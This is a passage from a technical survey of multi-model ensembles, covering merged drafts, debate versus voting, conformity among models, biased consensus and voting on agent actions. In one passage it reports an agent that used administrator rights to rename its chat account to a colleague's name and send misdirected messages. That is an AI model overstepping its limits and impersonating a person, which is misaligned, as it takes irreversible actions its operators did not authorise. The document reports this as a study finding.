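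The consolidator's prompt favored details that appeared in several drafts but allowed a useful fact from a single draft if it did not conflict with the others. The advocates' concerns did not conflict with anything, and the merged script kept other details found in only one draft. For instance, it repeats almost word for word the OpenAI draft's sentence about social media videos of agents making arrests, which no other draft mentioned. The published example does not include the source articles, so Llama may have invented the advocates' concerns, in which case dropping them was right. But the consolidator could not check this, because its prompt lists only the topic and the drafts as inputs. With the articles, it could have looked the concerns up.

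### Two versions of the Council study

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Council Mode*, do report measurements, but the April and September versions of the paper describe different studies.

In the April version, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered separately, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro merged their answers under headings for agreement, disagreement, unique findings and overall analysis. On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark that covers question answering, summaries and dialogue, the merged answers had an average hallucination rate of 10.7%. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 16.7%, so the relative reduction was 35.9%. Replacing the structured merge with a majority vote raised the rate to 14.2%.

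To explain the result, the April text multiplies error rates of 18%, 16% and 19% and concludes that all three models would hallucinate on the same claim only 0.55% of the time. This is correct only if the models err independently, which the text justifies by their different architectures. It acknowledges that correlations would weaken the effect in practice, but the rate could rise as high as 16% if the errors overlapped completely. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, which suggests that independence is a poor assumption.

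The April study also does not establish that the gain came from using different models. Merging three samples of GPT-5.4 gave a hallucination rate of 15.6%, but a fair comparison with Self-MoA would have used Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the three models. The reported fall in "bias variance", from at least 0.021 to 0.003, means that the system's scores varied less between subject areas. It does not measure how the system treated groups of people.

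The September version covers 100 research tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 wrote draft answers without search. Grok 4.6 then wrote notes that listed the drafts' claims, agreements, conflicts, calculations and named sources, with reasons for leaving claims out. Next, it wrote the final answer from the question and these notes, without seeing the drafts. A DeepSeek model scored each answer against a list of points that a good answer should contain and faults it should avoid.

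| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Council (notes first, then text) | 70.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.52 |
| Direct merging by Grok 4.6 | 69.12 |
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 |

Council scored 0.47 points higher than Claude Opus 5, its best member, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 1.61. It did better on 49 tasks and worse on 49. The study gives no good evidence that three drafts and two further calls were better than one call to Claude Opus 5. Someone who did not know which member was best would have gained more, since Council scored 6.18 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.34 higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

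Council scored 1.87 points more than direct merging, with an interval from 0.33 to 3.48, but the result depends on which tasks are included. On the 68 tasks where the provider returned the same version label for Grok under both methods, Council scored 1.69 points less, with an interval from −2.80 to −0.62. Together, the two averages imply a lead of about 9.4 points on the other 32 tasks. Wu and colleagues made this split after the fact, and the labels do not identify the exact model, so the result on the 68 tasks does not prove that written notes are harmful. But the overall gain may partly reflect differences between versions of Grok. A second judge scored 30 of the tasks and put the gain at 2.84 points, with an interval that just includes zero.

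The notes also increased token use and running time. The two stages together produced 26,471 tokens per task and took 480 seconds, compared with 8,642 tokens and 142 seconds for direct merging.

The notes may be most useful for auditing. One task asked about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans. According to the notes, no insurer could be named the best without comparing the wording of the policies, and the final answer gave conditional advice instead of a firm ranking. It scored 1 out of 4 for ranking providers, while two of the drafts scored 3. An auditor could find the reason for the missing ranking in the notes. It is less clear whether the omission was a mistake, because the scoring rewarded including a ranking and nobody checked the facts. Without fact-checking, the September study also does not measure how much the method reduces hallucination.

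Grok scored 50.19 on its own, which shows that a consolidator can produce a much better text than it would write unaided. This seems to contradict the MATH results, where a weak consolidator lowered accuracy. A plausible reason for the difference is that the consolidator of a research report can collect good points from several drafts, while a mathematics problem requires it to tell a right solution from a wrong one.

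### Merging reasoning steps

The written analysis can also cover individual steps of reasoning. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) sampled three solutions from each of four small open models. Another model split the 12 solutions into steps and recorded which earlier steps, or premises, each step relied on. Software then grouped steps with the same meaning, and the model checked the groups. The result is a single graph of all 12 lines of reasoning.

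Each step in the graph has a weight. For a starting fact, the weight is the share of solutions that state it. For a later step, it is

weight = (share of solutions with this step) × (average weight of its premises)

If different solutions reach the same step from different premises, the system uses the strongest set. Suppose 8 of 12 solutions contain a step, and its strongest premises have an average weight of 0.5. The step's weight is then 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The system returns the answer with the highest weight, so an answer can win a tied vote if the solutions that reach it share more of their reasoning.

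On seven benchmarks in law, science, medicine, logic and stories, this method was right 69.4% of the time. A majority vote over the same solutions scored 69.0% and Mixture-of-Agents 70.3%. The graph helped most with ties, which occurred on about 5% of questions. It picked the right answer in 49.4% of those cases, compared with 40.9% for a random choice. The method used 4.1 times as many tokens as the vote and about twice as many as Mixture-of-Agents. When a smaller model extracted the steps, accuracy fell slightly below that of the vote.

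These results do not justify the cost on accuracy alone, but the graph makes disagreements easier to inspect. In one tax question, eight of the 12 solutions were based on the wrong assumption that Alice was the taxpayer. The vote shows only the eight-to-four split, while the graph also shows the step where the two groups diverge. Eighteen student volunteers looked for such steps in graphs, in vote counts with the full solutions, and in transcripts of models debating. They were between 79% and 82% accurate with each format, but their median time per question was 3.4 minutes with graphs, 5.1 with vote counts and 4.4 with transcripts.

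### How consolidation goes wrong

Much of the evidence on consolidators' errors comes from studies of models that choose between answers, because researchers can score a choice more easily than a merged report. The same weaknesses probably affect merging, though perhaps at different rates.

An error that appears in every draft is likely to survive merging. Parulekar and colleagues acknowledge that a shared error gains weight in their graph just as a shared truth does. In the September Council study, the final answers kept 99.1% of the desired points that all three drafts had covered, and a unanimous false claim might pass through just as easily. The prompts for Grok included a warning that agreement alone does not establish truth, but the study did not test whether the warning worked. A builder can check for shared errors by looking up a sample of the unanimous claims, starting with those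 that would do the most harm if wrong. A builder can also plant the same false figure in every draft, supply a source with the right one, and count how often the consolidator corrects it.

Consolidators also drop true claims that only one draft makes. In the debates that *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined, three models split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of those, or 25.5%. Most lone answers were wrong, but enough were right that a consolidator has to judge each one instead of discarding them all. In *PoTRE* (2026), when wrong answers outnumbered the right one, a model that read all the candidates recovered the right one in 22% to 41% of cases.

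Comparing answers at the point where their reasoning diverges seems to help. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested this method on questions where the majority answer was wrong and a minority answer was right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method picked the right answer in 65.4% of these cases, compared with 6.7% for an ordinary model judge. On harder competition problems, the difference was smaller, with 81.8% for the method and 72.7% for the judge. The method was also right more often than the judge when the majority was correct, so it did not simply favour minority answers. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to combine solutions.

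These questions had one right answer. With long texts, part of the loss comes from dropped points. Council kept only 51.1% of the desired points that a single draft had covered, and direct merging kept 43.7%. Models that summarise public opinion have a similar weakness. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarised 1,000 responses to a policy question, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest.

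The gum inflammation example from Bandara and colleagues shows why this problem is hard to avoid. Only Llama's draft reported inflammation in the lower jaw. It named all six lower teeth in the reference label and gave the right severity for four. Because the other drafts did not mention these findings, the consolidator called them "less reliable" and recommended another examination. But that caution was correct for another finding in Llama's draft, severe inflammation at an upper tooth that the label does not list. To check for true claims that were dropped, a builder can require a written reason whenever the consolidator leaves out a claim found in only one draft, and have a person check a sample of these claims against the sources.

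A third kind of error is adding new claims. In the radio-signal example, two models returned the label "SSVT" with a misspelled "unknown", and the third returned only "unknown". The consolidator wrote that SSVT stands for "Sudden Signal Variation Transient", an expansion found in none of the drafts, even though the prompt had forbidden outside knowledge. It also misread one of the two "SSVT" labels as lacking the "unknown" and described the model that returned it as confident.

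Errors can enter even earlier, when a model breaks the drafts into claims. People who checked 90 of the reasoning steps in the Parulekar study found 64% fully grounded in the original solution, 32% partly grounded and 3% unsupported. Council's final answers also covered 21 of the 933 desired points that no draft had covered adequately. Some of these may be legitimate combinations of partial points from several drafts, which is a benefit of merging. To find unsupported claims, the builder can split the final text into claims and match each to a draft or a source. The builder should then find a source for each unmatched claim or delete it.

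The order of the drafts can also affect the result. *Beyond Majority Voting* measured how often models picked the first of two options when the order was random. GPT-3.5 did so 76% of the time, GPT-4o close to 50%, and a small Qwen model 21%. An even split does not rule out an effect, because a model could favour the first option on some questions and the second on others. Ding's shuffling test showed that the order of options could still change GPT-4.1's answers. The September Council study kept the order fixed, so it cannot show whether order mattered. A builder can run the consolidator again with the drafts in reverse order and look for claims that appear in only one of the final texts. Running it twice in the *same* order shows how much of the difference is random.

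Finally, a consolidator may favour drafts in its own style. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that two Llama models preferred their own summaries to those of other models. Further training reduced this preference, especially when people had written the training texts. Using several judges helps only partly. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a vote among judges from five model families significantly reduced self-preference for four of the five on a coding test. On a test of following instructions, none of the reductions was significant on its own. Some of the preference remained because the judges wrongly approved the same outputs.

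A simple precaution is to remove model names from the drafts and use a consolidator that did not write any of them, as the September Council study did. If the consolidator has to be a model that wrote one of the drafts, the builder needs to check whether it prefers its own draft out of bias or because that draft is better. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) does this for summaries by asking outside judges about the same pairs. For consolidation, the builder can have people, or models from other companies, decide the conflicts that the consolidator has already settled, without knowing which model wrote each draft. If they overrule the consolidator more often when it sided with its own draft than when it sided with another model's, it is probably favouring its own work.

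## Letting models discuss before they answer

A consolidator reads the members' drafts, but the members don't see each other's. In a discussion, the members read each other's answers and can revise their own before the system produces a final answer. A member that made a mistake may correct it after reading a better argument, but a member that was right may also adopt a wrong answer from the others.

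The standard form of discussion is multi-agent debate:

1. Each member answers the question separately.
2. The software sends the question to every member again, together with the answers from the previous round.
3. Each member writes a new answer, which may be the same as its old one.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
5. A majority vote over the last answers decides.

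Members of a debate don't have to defend a side. With five members, the first answers take five model calls and each round of revision takes five more, so a debate with two rounds of revision takes 15.

Du and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to MIT News, it only requires models to exchange text, so it also works with commercial models whose inner workings are closed. Many variants followed. ReConcile, which Chen, Saha and Bansal published in 2024, has different models hold a "round table" discussion and gives confident answers more weight. The iterative consensus ensemble, which Omar and colleagues published in 2025, also works towards agreement in repeated steps.

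### Comparing debate with a vote

Because a debate ends in a vote, it can beat a single answer even if the discussion achieves nothing. To separate the two effects, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, also counted the votes before any discussion. They used five copies of one small model on seven tests, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and formal logic. These are the average accuracies when every member sees all the answers:

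| Method | Calls per question | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote over the first answers | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 20 | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, five rounds | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote won with at most a third of the calls. With Qwen, though, its entire lead over the two-round debate came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%. On the other six tests, the debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded. Two rounds of discussion therefore usually gained little or nothing over a vote, and they did much worse on arithmetic.

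Showing each agent only some of the other answers made little difference, but when a central agent wrote the revised answer, both models' average scores fell below that of a single answer. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the two-round debate scored 94.0%. Assigning roles such as doctor and psychologist gave debate a small lead on medical questions, with 84.2% compared with 82.4% for the vote. But when agents with roles such as mathematician and lawyer discussed school mathematics, the debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%.

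### Why discussion may leave average accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model of how opinions change. It treats a member's opinion as an urn containing, for example, three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one. The member answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. It then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one matching ball to the urn for each.

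On average, three of the five answers are right, so the urn will hold six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%. In a single debate, four right answers would raise the share to 70% and two would lower it to 50%, but these changes cancel out over many debates. The share is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next step equals its present value.

In this example, a vote over the five first answers is right 68% of the time, compared with about 67% after one round of discussion. The revised answers all depend on the same five first answers, so they are no longer independent, and the vote has less random error to remove.

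The urn model includes only the answers, not the reasons for them, so it leaves out the main argument for debate. If a sound argument persuades more often than a faulty one, a right answer should add more than one ball, and the share of balls for right answers would rise. The theorem therefore shows that discussion helps the average member only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. In the experiments, the members' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, so right answers seem to have had little persuasive advantage among these small models.

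Choi and colleagues also tested two rules meant to make members keep good answers. Under the first, a member kept its answer if that answer matched the previous round's majority. Under the second, each member adopted the majority answer with 30% probability. With two rounds, both rules raised Qwen's average from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the score from voting before discussion.

An idealised version, in which a member keeps any right answer it produces, reached 82.9% after five rounds. This version requires the answer key. It also overstates what better discussion could achieve, because a member that is only guessing gets another chance in every round.

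### Evidence in favour of discussion

Having models discuss only the questions they disagreed on did better than a vote. In *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested five instances of GPT-4 on 325 questions from the US medical licensing exam. If all five agreed, their answer was final. Otherwise, a GPT-4 facilitator summarised the reasons on each side, wrote a question about the point in dispute and asked all five to answer again, repeating this until they agreed.

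One question was about a woman who lies down after standing. Three instances answered that pressure sensors in the neck arteries would become more active, and two disagreed. The facilitator asked whether the body's control of blood pressure could reduce the need for these sensors, or whether the rise in pressure would stimulate them anyway.

The majority answer before discussion was right on 298 questions (91.7%), and the consensus after discussion was right on 308 (94.8%). Discussion corrected 10 of 19 wrong majority answers and overturned 2 of 46 right ones. These changes give a net gain of eight, but the totals differ by ten, so the published counts are slightly inconsistent. The result is statistically significant, but it rests on 12 changed answers. Corrections were an estimated five times as likely as new errors, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 22.8.

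Discussion added a moderate number of model calls because only about 22% of the questions needed it. If each of those took three further rounds, the members would make about eight calls per question on average, compared with five for the vote, and the facilitator would add more. A vote over eight or more separate answers would have been a fairer comparison, but Shaikh and colleagues did not test one. They also did not ask the five instances again without showing them the summary. Some of the 19 wrong majorities were probably bad luck, and a second attempt might have corrected them without discussion.

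Discussion could spread a right answer that one instance already had, but on the ten questions where all five instances began with a wrong answer, it never led to a right one.

Three differences may explain why this study found a benefit and Choi and colleagues did not. This study used GPT-4, which is a stronger model, the facilitator directed attention to the point in dispute, and unanimous answers, with one exception, did not go to discussion. Model strength may not be the main reason, because debate had no advantage over the vote with the larger Qwen2.5-32B either. Neither study tested the other two factors separately.

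### How readily models follow a wrong group

Researchers can measure the effect of other members' answers more directly by writing those answers themselves. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, read short messages from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)", and answered again. The peers all gave the right answer in one condition and the same wrong answer in another. In a mixed condition, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

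The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers with mixed peers and 62.9% when all the peers were wrong, an increase of 47.3 percentage points. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with mixed peers and 51.5% when all the peers were right, an increase of only 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that agreement among peers misleads models much more easily than it corrects them.

The choice of baseline exaggerates this difference. Mixed peers are not neutral, because the right answer has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one. This keeps the rate of abandoned answers low and the rate of corrections high before the comparison begins. Comparing the two unanimous groups directly gives a smaller gap, 62.9% compared with 51.5%, and the models differ widely:

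| Model | Right answers abandoned when all peers are wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Qwen almost always adopted a unanimous group's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong, while Gemma rarely changed its own. The other three models were easier to mislead than to correct, perhaps partly because the questions a model first got wrong were harder. The peers also gave no reasons for their answers, and reasons might have helped most on those harder questions.

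Discussion can also lead models that gave different wrong answers to agree on one, which is harder to outvote. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to it. With mixed peers, only 20.7% changed to a different wrong answer.

Simply asking again also changed some answers. When all six peers wrote that they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers. Studies that attribute every change between the first and last rounds to discussion will therefore overstate its influence.

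### How a slight preference becomes a consensus

Members can also reinforce a preference they already share. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, studied this in two tasks, each with seven rounds. In the investment task, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed how to invest $10,000, read the other proposals and revised their own. Okawa measured bias as the share of the money in US assets. In the judging task, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 chose between the two models' answers to 148 questions, and the bias was a judge's preference for its own model's answers.

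Okawa varied the sampling temperature from 0 to 1.5. Below about 0.5, the group reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures, the initial preference had less influence on the result. The low-temperature groups also earned lower investment returns and agreed less with human judges.

The judging result is the more convincing of the two. US companies make up well over half of the world's stock market by value, so a large US share is not necessarily a bias. The returns covered only about five weeks, from December 2025 to January 2026, and a different period could have favoured the opposite choice.

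To explain the pattern, Okawa borrows an equation from the physics of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. For a choice between two options, a simplified version is

m(t+1) = tanh[(J × m(t) + h) / T]

- *m(t)* is the group's lean in round *t*. It is +1 if every member chooses the first option, −1 if every member chooses the second, and 0 for an even split.
- *J* is how strongly members follow one another.
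- *h* is the preference that each member has without any influence from the others. It is positive if the member favours the first option.
- *T* is the amount of randomness, which Okawa equates with the sampling temperature.
- *tanh*, the hyperbolic tangent, is a function that leaves small numbers almost unchanged and keeps large ones between −1 and +1.

Suppose the group starts with an even split (*m* = 0), and that *J* is 1 and *h* is 0.05, a very slight preference. At *T* = 0.5, the first step gives tanh(0.05 / 0.5) = 0.10. The next gives tanh((0.10 + 0.05) / 0.5) = 0.29. At *T* = 2, the same preference has little effect:

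| Round | Lean at T = 0.5 | Lean at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A lean of 0.10 means that 55% of the members choose the first option, and a lean of 0.95 means that nearly 98% do. At *T* = 2, the share never rises above about 52.5%. The results differ because each round multiplies a small lean by roughly *J*/*T* before adding the effect of *h*. This multiplication doubles the lean at *T* = 0.5 and halves it at *T* = 2, and the threshold between growing and shrinking is where *J* equals *T*.

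Okawa's full version adds random variation, because real debates have few members and their behaviour changes gradually around the threshold. It also replaces *J* with each member's tendency to conform multiplied by the number of other members it can see. The equation therefore predicts that a bias will grow more easily in a large group where all members see each other's answers. Limiting who sees whose answers did weaken the consensus in the experiments.

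The equation fitted well on simple tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between the letters O and I or, in a test of gender stereotypes, assigning jobs to Jane or John. But on the stereotype test, the fitted tendency to conform was negative for the GPT models. Taken literally, this would mean that they moved away from the others' choices. That is hard to reconcile with the consensus that groups of GPT models reached elsewhere in the study. The equation shows how a slight preference can grow, but it may not describe every model accurately.

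### Mixing different agents

If the members prefer different options, their influences partly cancel. In the example at *T* = 0.5, suppose half the members still have *h* = 0.05, but the other half slightly favour the second option, with *h* = −0.03. The group's lean is then the average of the two halves' responses. After five rounds it is 0.53 instead of 0.95. The mixture only delays the consensus, and the lean passes 0.9 by the seventh round. If both halves favour the same option equally, mixing them makes no difference.

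Okawa tested groups of three at a temperature of 1.2, while artificially pushing the members towards one option or the other. When all three were copies of the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek), the final lean ranged from −0.7 to 0.5. With one of each, it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2, so the mixed group still leaned towards an option, but less strongly.

Mixing copies of one model at different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance in the investment and judging tasks. The temperatures in these mixtures were all between 1.3 and 1.7, so the experiment does not show that mixing would reduce bias at the low temperatures where it was worst. The paper lists six investing agents and ten judging agents for this experiment, the reverse of the first, which makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret.

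### Choices for a builder

Every member should answer before it receives any other member's answer, and the software should store these first answers. They can be used for a vote without running the models again, and they preserve the original disagreement. In the medical study, semantic entropy fell to almost zero by the final round even when the consensus was wrong. A system that withholds answers when its members disagree should therefore measure disagreement before the discussion.

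In later rounds, the builder can hide how many members support each answer by showing each different answer once, with the best argument for it and no names or titles. Titles are a particular problem because they can draw members towards a wrong answer almost as strongly as towards a right one. When Qu and colleagues increased the number of peers with labels such as "team leader" from one to five, changes towards those peers' answer rose by about 30 percentage points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong. Hiding the count also removes useful information, because a large majority is often right, and none of these studies tested hiding it.

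One or two rounds of discussion are probably enough, and only when the first answers differ. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, average accuracy was lower after three and five rounds than after two. Continuing until all the models agree is riskier than setting a fixed limit, because it removes any disagreement that the user could take as a warning.

Asking models for reasons helps only if something checks those reasons. When the rest of the group agreed on a wrong answer, models abandoned 63.9% of their right answers. An instruction to think step by step reduced this to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correction. Asking them to reconsider at the end reduced it to 41.2%, but the share of wrong answers they corrected when the rest of the group agreed on the right one fell from 52.7% to 33.4%. Both instructions mostly made the models less likely to change their answers,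 whether right or wrong. Qu and colleagues recommend checking each answer against evidence instead, though they did not test this. A builder could require any model that changes its answer to name the calculation or source that refutes the old one, and have software run the calculation or look up the source.

Finally, the builder should use questions with known answers to compare the debate with two votes, one over the members' first answers and one over as many separate answers as the debate uses calls. For five members and two rounds of debate, that is 15 answers. Counting how many answers the debate changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong also helps, because a small net gain can hide many changes in both directions. If the debate does not beat the 15-answer vote, the extra calls are better used for separate answers.

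## Checking the steps of an agent's task

A model's mistaken action, such as a wrong payment or file change, can do more damage than a wrong answer because later steps build on the result and some actions are impossible to undo.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would not have restored the account's name or withdrawn the message.

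The same researchers had Claude analyse 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. Claude judged that restoring the agent's state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, and that in 56 the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The researchers did not rerun the agents to test these judgements.

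### How errors accumulate

Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. It completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Now let three members take a majority vote on every step. If their errors are independent and wrong votes always match, the vote fails when at least two members are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

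The chance of completing the task rises to 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or 97%.

If all three members share half of their errors, they are wrong together on 0.5% of steps. The other half of their errors rarely coincide and add less than 0.01%.

| Method | Error per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 1% | 37% |
| Three members, independent errors | 0.03% | 97% |
| Three members, half of errors shared | 0.51% | 60% |

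Adding members to the last ensemble would never raise its success rate above 61%, because the shared errors alone limit it to 0.995¹⁰⁰.

An agent can sometimes notice and repair a mistake, which makes the calculation too pessimistic. Mistakes also cause other mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified 3,144 errors that agents made when carrying out actions. It found that 35% were original faults and the rest followed from an earlier mistake. A vote that stops one original fault may therefore prevent several later ones. If the fault gets through, every member may receive the same false information at the next step and agree on the wrong action. Early votes are especially valuable because an agent has fewer ways to recover as a task proceeds (*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, 2026).

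### What members can vote on

Members can vote on a plan, a single action or the final result. In each case the software needs a rule for deciding when two proposals are equivalent.

| Output | When two proposals count as the same |
|---|---|
| Plan | They contain the same steps and respect the same dependencies, which usually takes another model to judge |
| Tool call | They name the same tool and the same arguments, once software has put both in a standard form |
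| File edit | The edited programs behave the same way on a set of tests, even if the text differs |
| Final result | They give the same answer or leave the files and databases in the same state |

Suppose two members propose paying £1,200 for invoice 1042, and a third proposes paying £1,200 for invoice 1024. One of the first two writes the amount as "1200.00" and lists it before the invoice number. Software can remove those formatting differences and count two votes against one. Comparing embeddings would be risky because all three calls look nearly alike. Account numbers, recipients and amounts need an exact match. A looser comparison suits free text, such as the body of an email.

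Voting only on the final result is simpler, but errors can build up within each run. If three independent runs each succeed 37% of the time, at least two succeed 30% of the time. Programs are also hard to compare as text. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) counts a vote over several coding runs as correct if most of the programs pass the tests. This works for scoring a benchmark, but a builder who had those tests could choose a program that passed.

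The vote has to come before the action. If five members each send a payment and then compare results, the supplier receives five payments. Ordinary software avoids duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiving service ignores a repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that this protection can fail with agents, because a model writes the request afresh each time and the new version may not match the old key. A restored agent can also send a payment that has already gone through. A safer order is as follows:

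1. Each member proposes the next action without carrying it out. Members can still run searches and other read-only calls, or edit separate copies of a file.
2. Software puts the proposals in a standard form and counts the matches.
3. If one proposal has enough votes, software checks it against fixed rules, such as a spending limit. Otherwise, it asks a person or collects more proposals.
4. Software carries out the action once, with a key that it created and stored beforehand.
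5. Before the next step, software looks up the actual state of the account or file to confirm that the action had the intended effect.

### Reliability figures that assume independent errors

Two papers from January 2026 promise very low error rates from voting, but their figures depend on independent errors.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company Lyzr that divides a task into small actions and has five members, drawn from different model families, attempt each one. Software groups the outputs by their embeddings. If the vote is contested, the system adds members, up to 13. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities, which the paper reports the system achieved in invoice processing, customer support and contract analysis. That would be a 14,700-fold improvement on a single GPT-4o-mini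 agent with a 5% error rate.

According to the paper's appendix, the defect rates come from the binomial formula, which the jury theorem also uses. They are therefore predictions, and the paper reports no count of actions or defects to test them against. Confirming such a rate with 95% confidence would take almost 900,000 graded actions with no defects. The formula also gives a different rate from the one advertised, about one defect per million for 13 independent members that are each wrong 5% of the time.

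The paper also has a formula for correlated errors:

error = ρ × p + (1 − ρ) × (error if independent)

where *p* is each member's error rate and ρ is the correlation between members' errors. Patel and colleagues put this correlation at about 0.08 for models from different families. With *p* at 5%, the first term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 defects per million. At that rate, a task with 100 actions would succeed 67% of the time. The paper states that the design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but solving its own formula for 13 members gives a limit of about 0.00005. It does acknowledge that voting cannot correct errors that all the members share.

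One of its examples is more useful than the headline figure. Five members split three to two on whether a security problem in a support ticket was "Critical" or "High". Four more votes made it six to three for "Critical", and the split also prompted a human review.

Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, run the same prompt many times in fresh sessions and ask a judge whether each answer is correct. A panel of judges then votes on the accepted answers, and software randomly picks one of the answers that pass. If each run is right half the time, the chance that ten runs are all wrong is about one in a thousand.

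In the experiments, Qwen3-4B generated the answers for three tasks that asked for a particular word from a short prompt. The judges were simulated by software that reversed the correct verdict 25% of the time, independently for each judge. With these judges, a panel of 17 accepts a wrong answer about 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for one judge. The results matched the theory closely, but they are weak evidence about real judges because the simulation made the judges' errors independent of one another.

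Real judges share errors. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

### A million steps without an error

Voting on steps has had one major success with a real model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, made all of them correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode.

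Each model call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move with the resulting position. MAKER accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If a sample is right with probability *p* and all wrong samples agree, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With *p* at 99%, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of finishing all the moves without an error. A lead of four gives a 99% chance, because the extra vote cuts the error rate per step by a factor of about 99. The model's actual error rate was closer to one in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough.

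The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The prompt contains the full strategy, so the model never has to plan. Every step has exactly one right answer, so software can compare answers character by character. Nothing outside the puzzle changes while the members vote. Errors were rare and fairly evenly spread. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong in both. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models could carry out a long procedure.

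Even here, one step needed 18 votes. The paper prints two wrong answers in which the model treated the bottom disk on a peg as the top one and proposed the same illegal move. The answers gave different positions after the move, so the exact-match rule counted them as different answers.

MAKER also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, and the first two votes were both wrong on more steps when software tried to repair bad formatting instead. Discarding answers is easy when another sample costs little, but a builder should check that it doesn't remove the hardest cases from the vote.

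Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, show how much the result depends on errors being evenly spread. They tested Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places, and again gave the models the strategy. Most moves were easy, but in larger puzzles the model o4-mini got the same few moves wrong more than half the time, so additional votes on those moves only repeated the mistake. Voting raised the share of puzzles solved from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces on each side, but only from 0% to 16% with 12.

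Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, has the model predict several moves ahead when its first votes disagree, since a bad move may lead to an obvious contradiction later. It solved all the puzzles with 11 pieces and 56% of those with 12. If the first votes all agree on a wrong move, LEAD accepts it without looking ahead. The difficult moves differed between models, so an ensemble of different models might do better, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test one.

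### Voting on real websites

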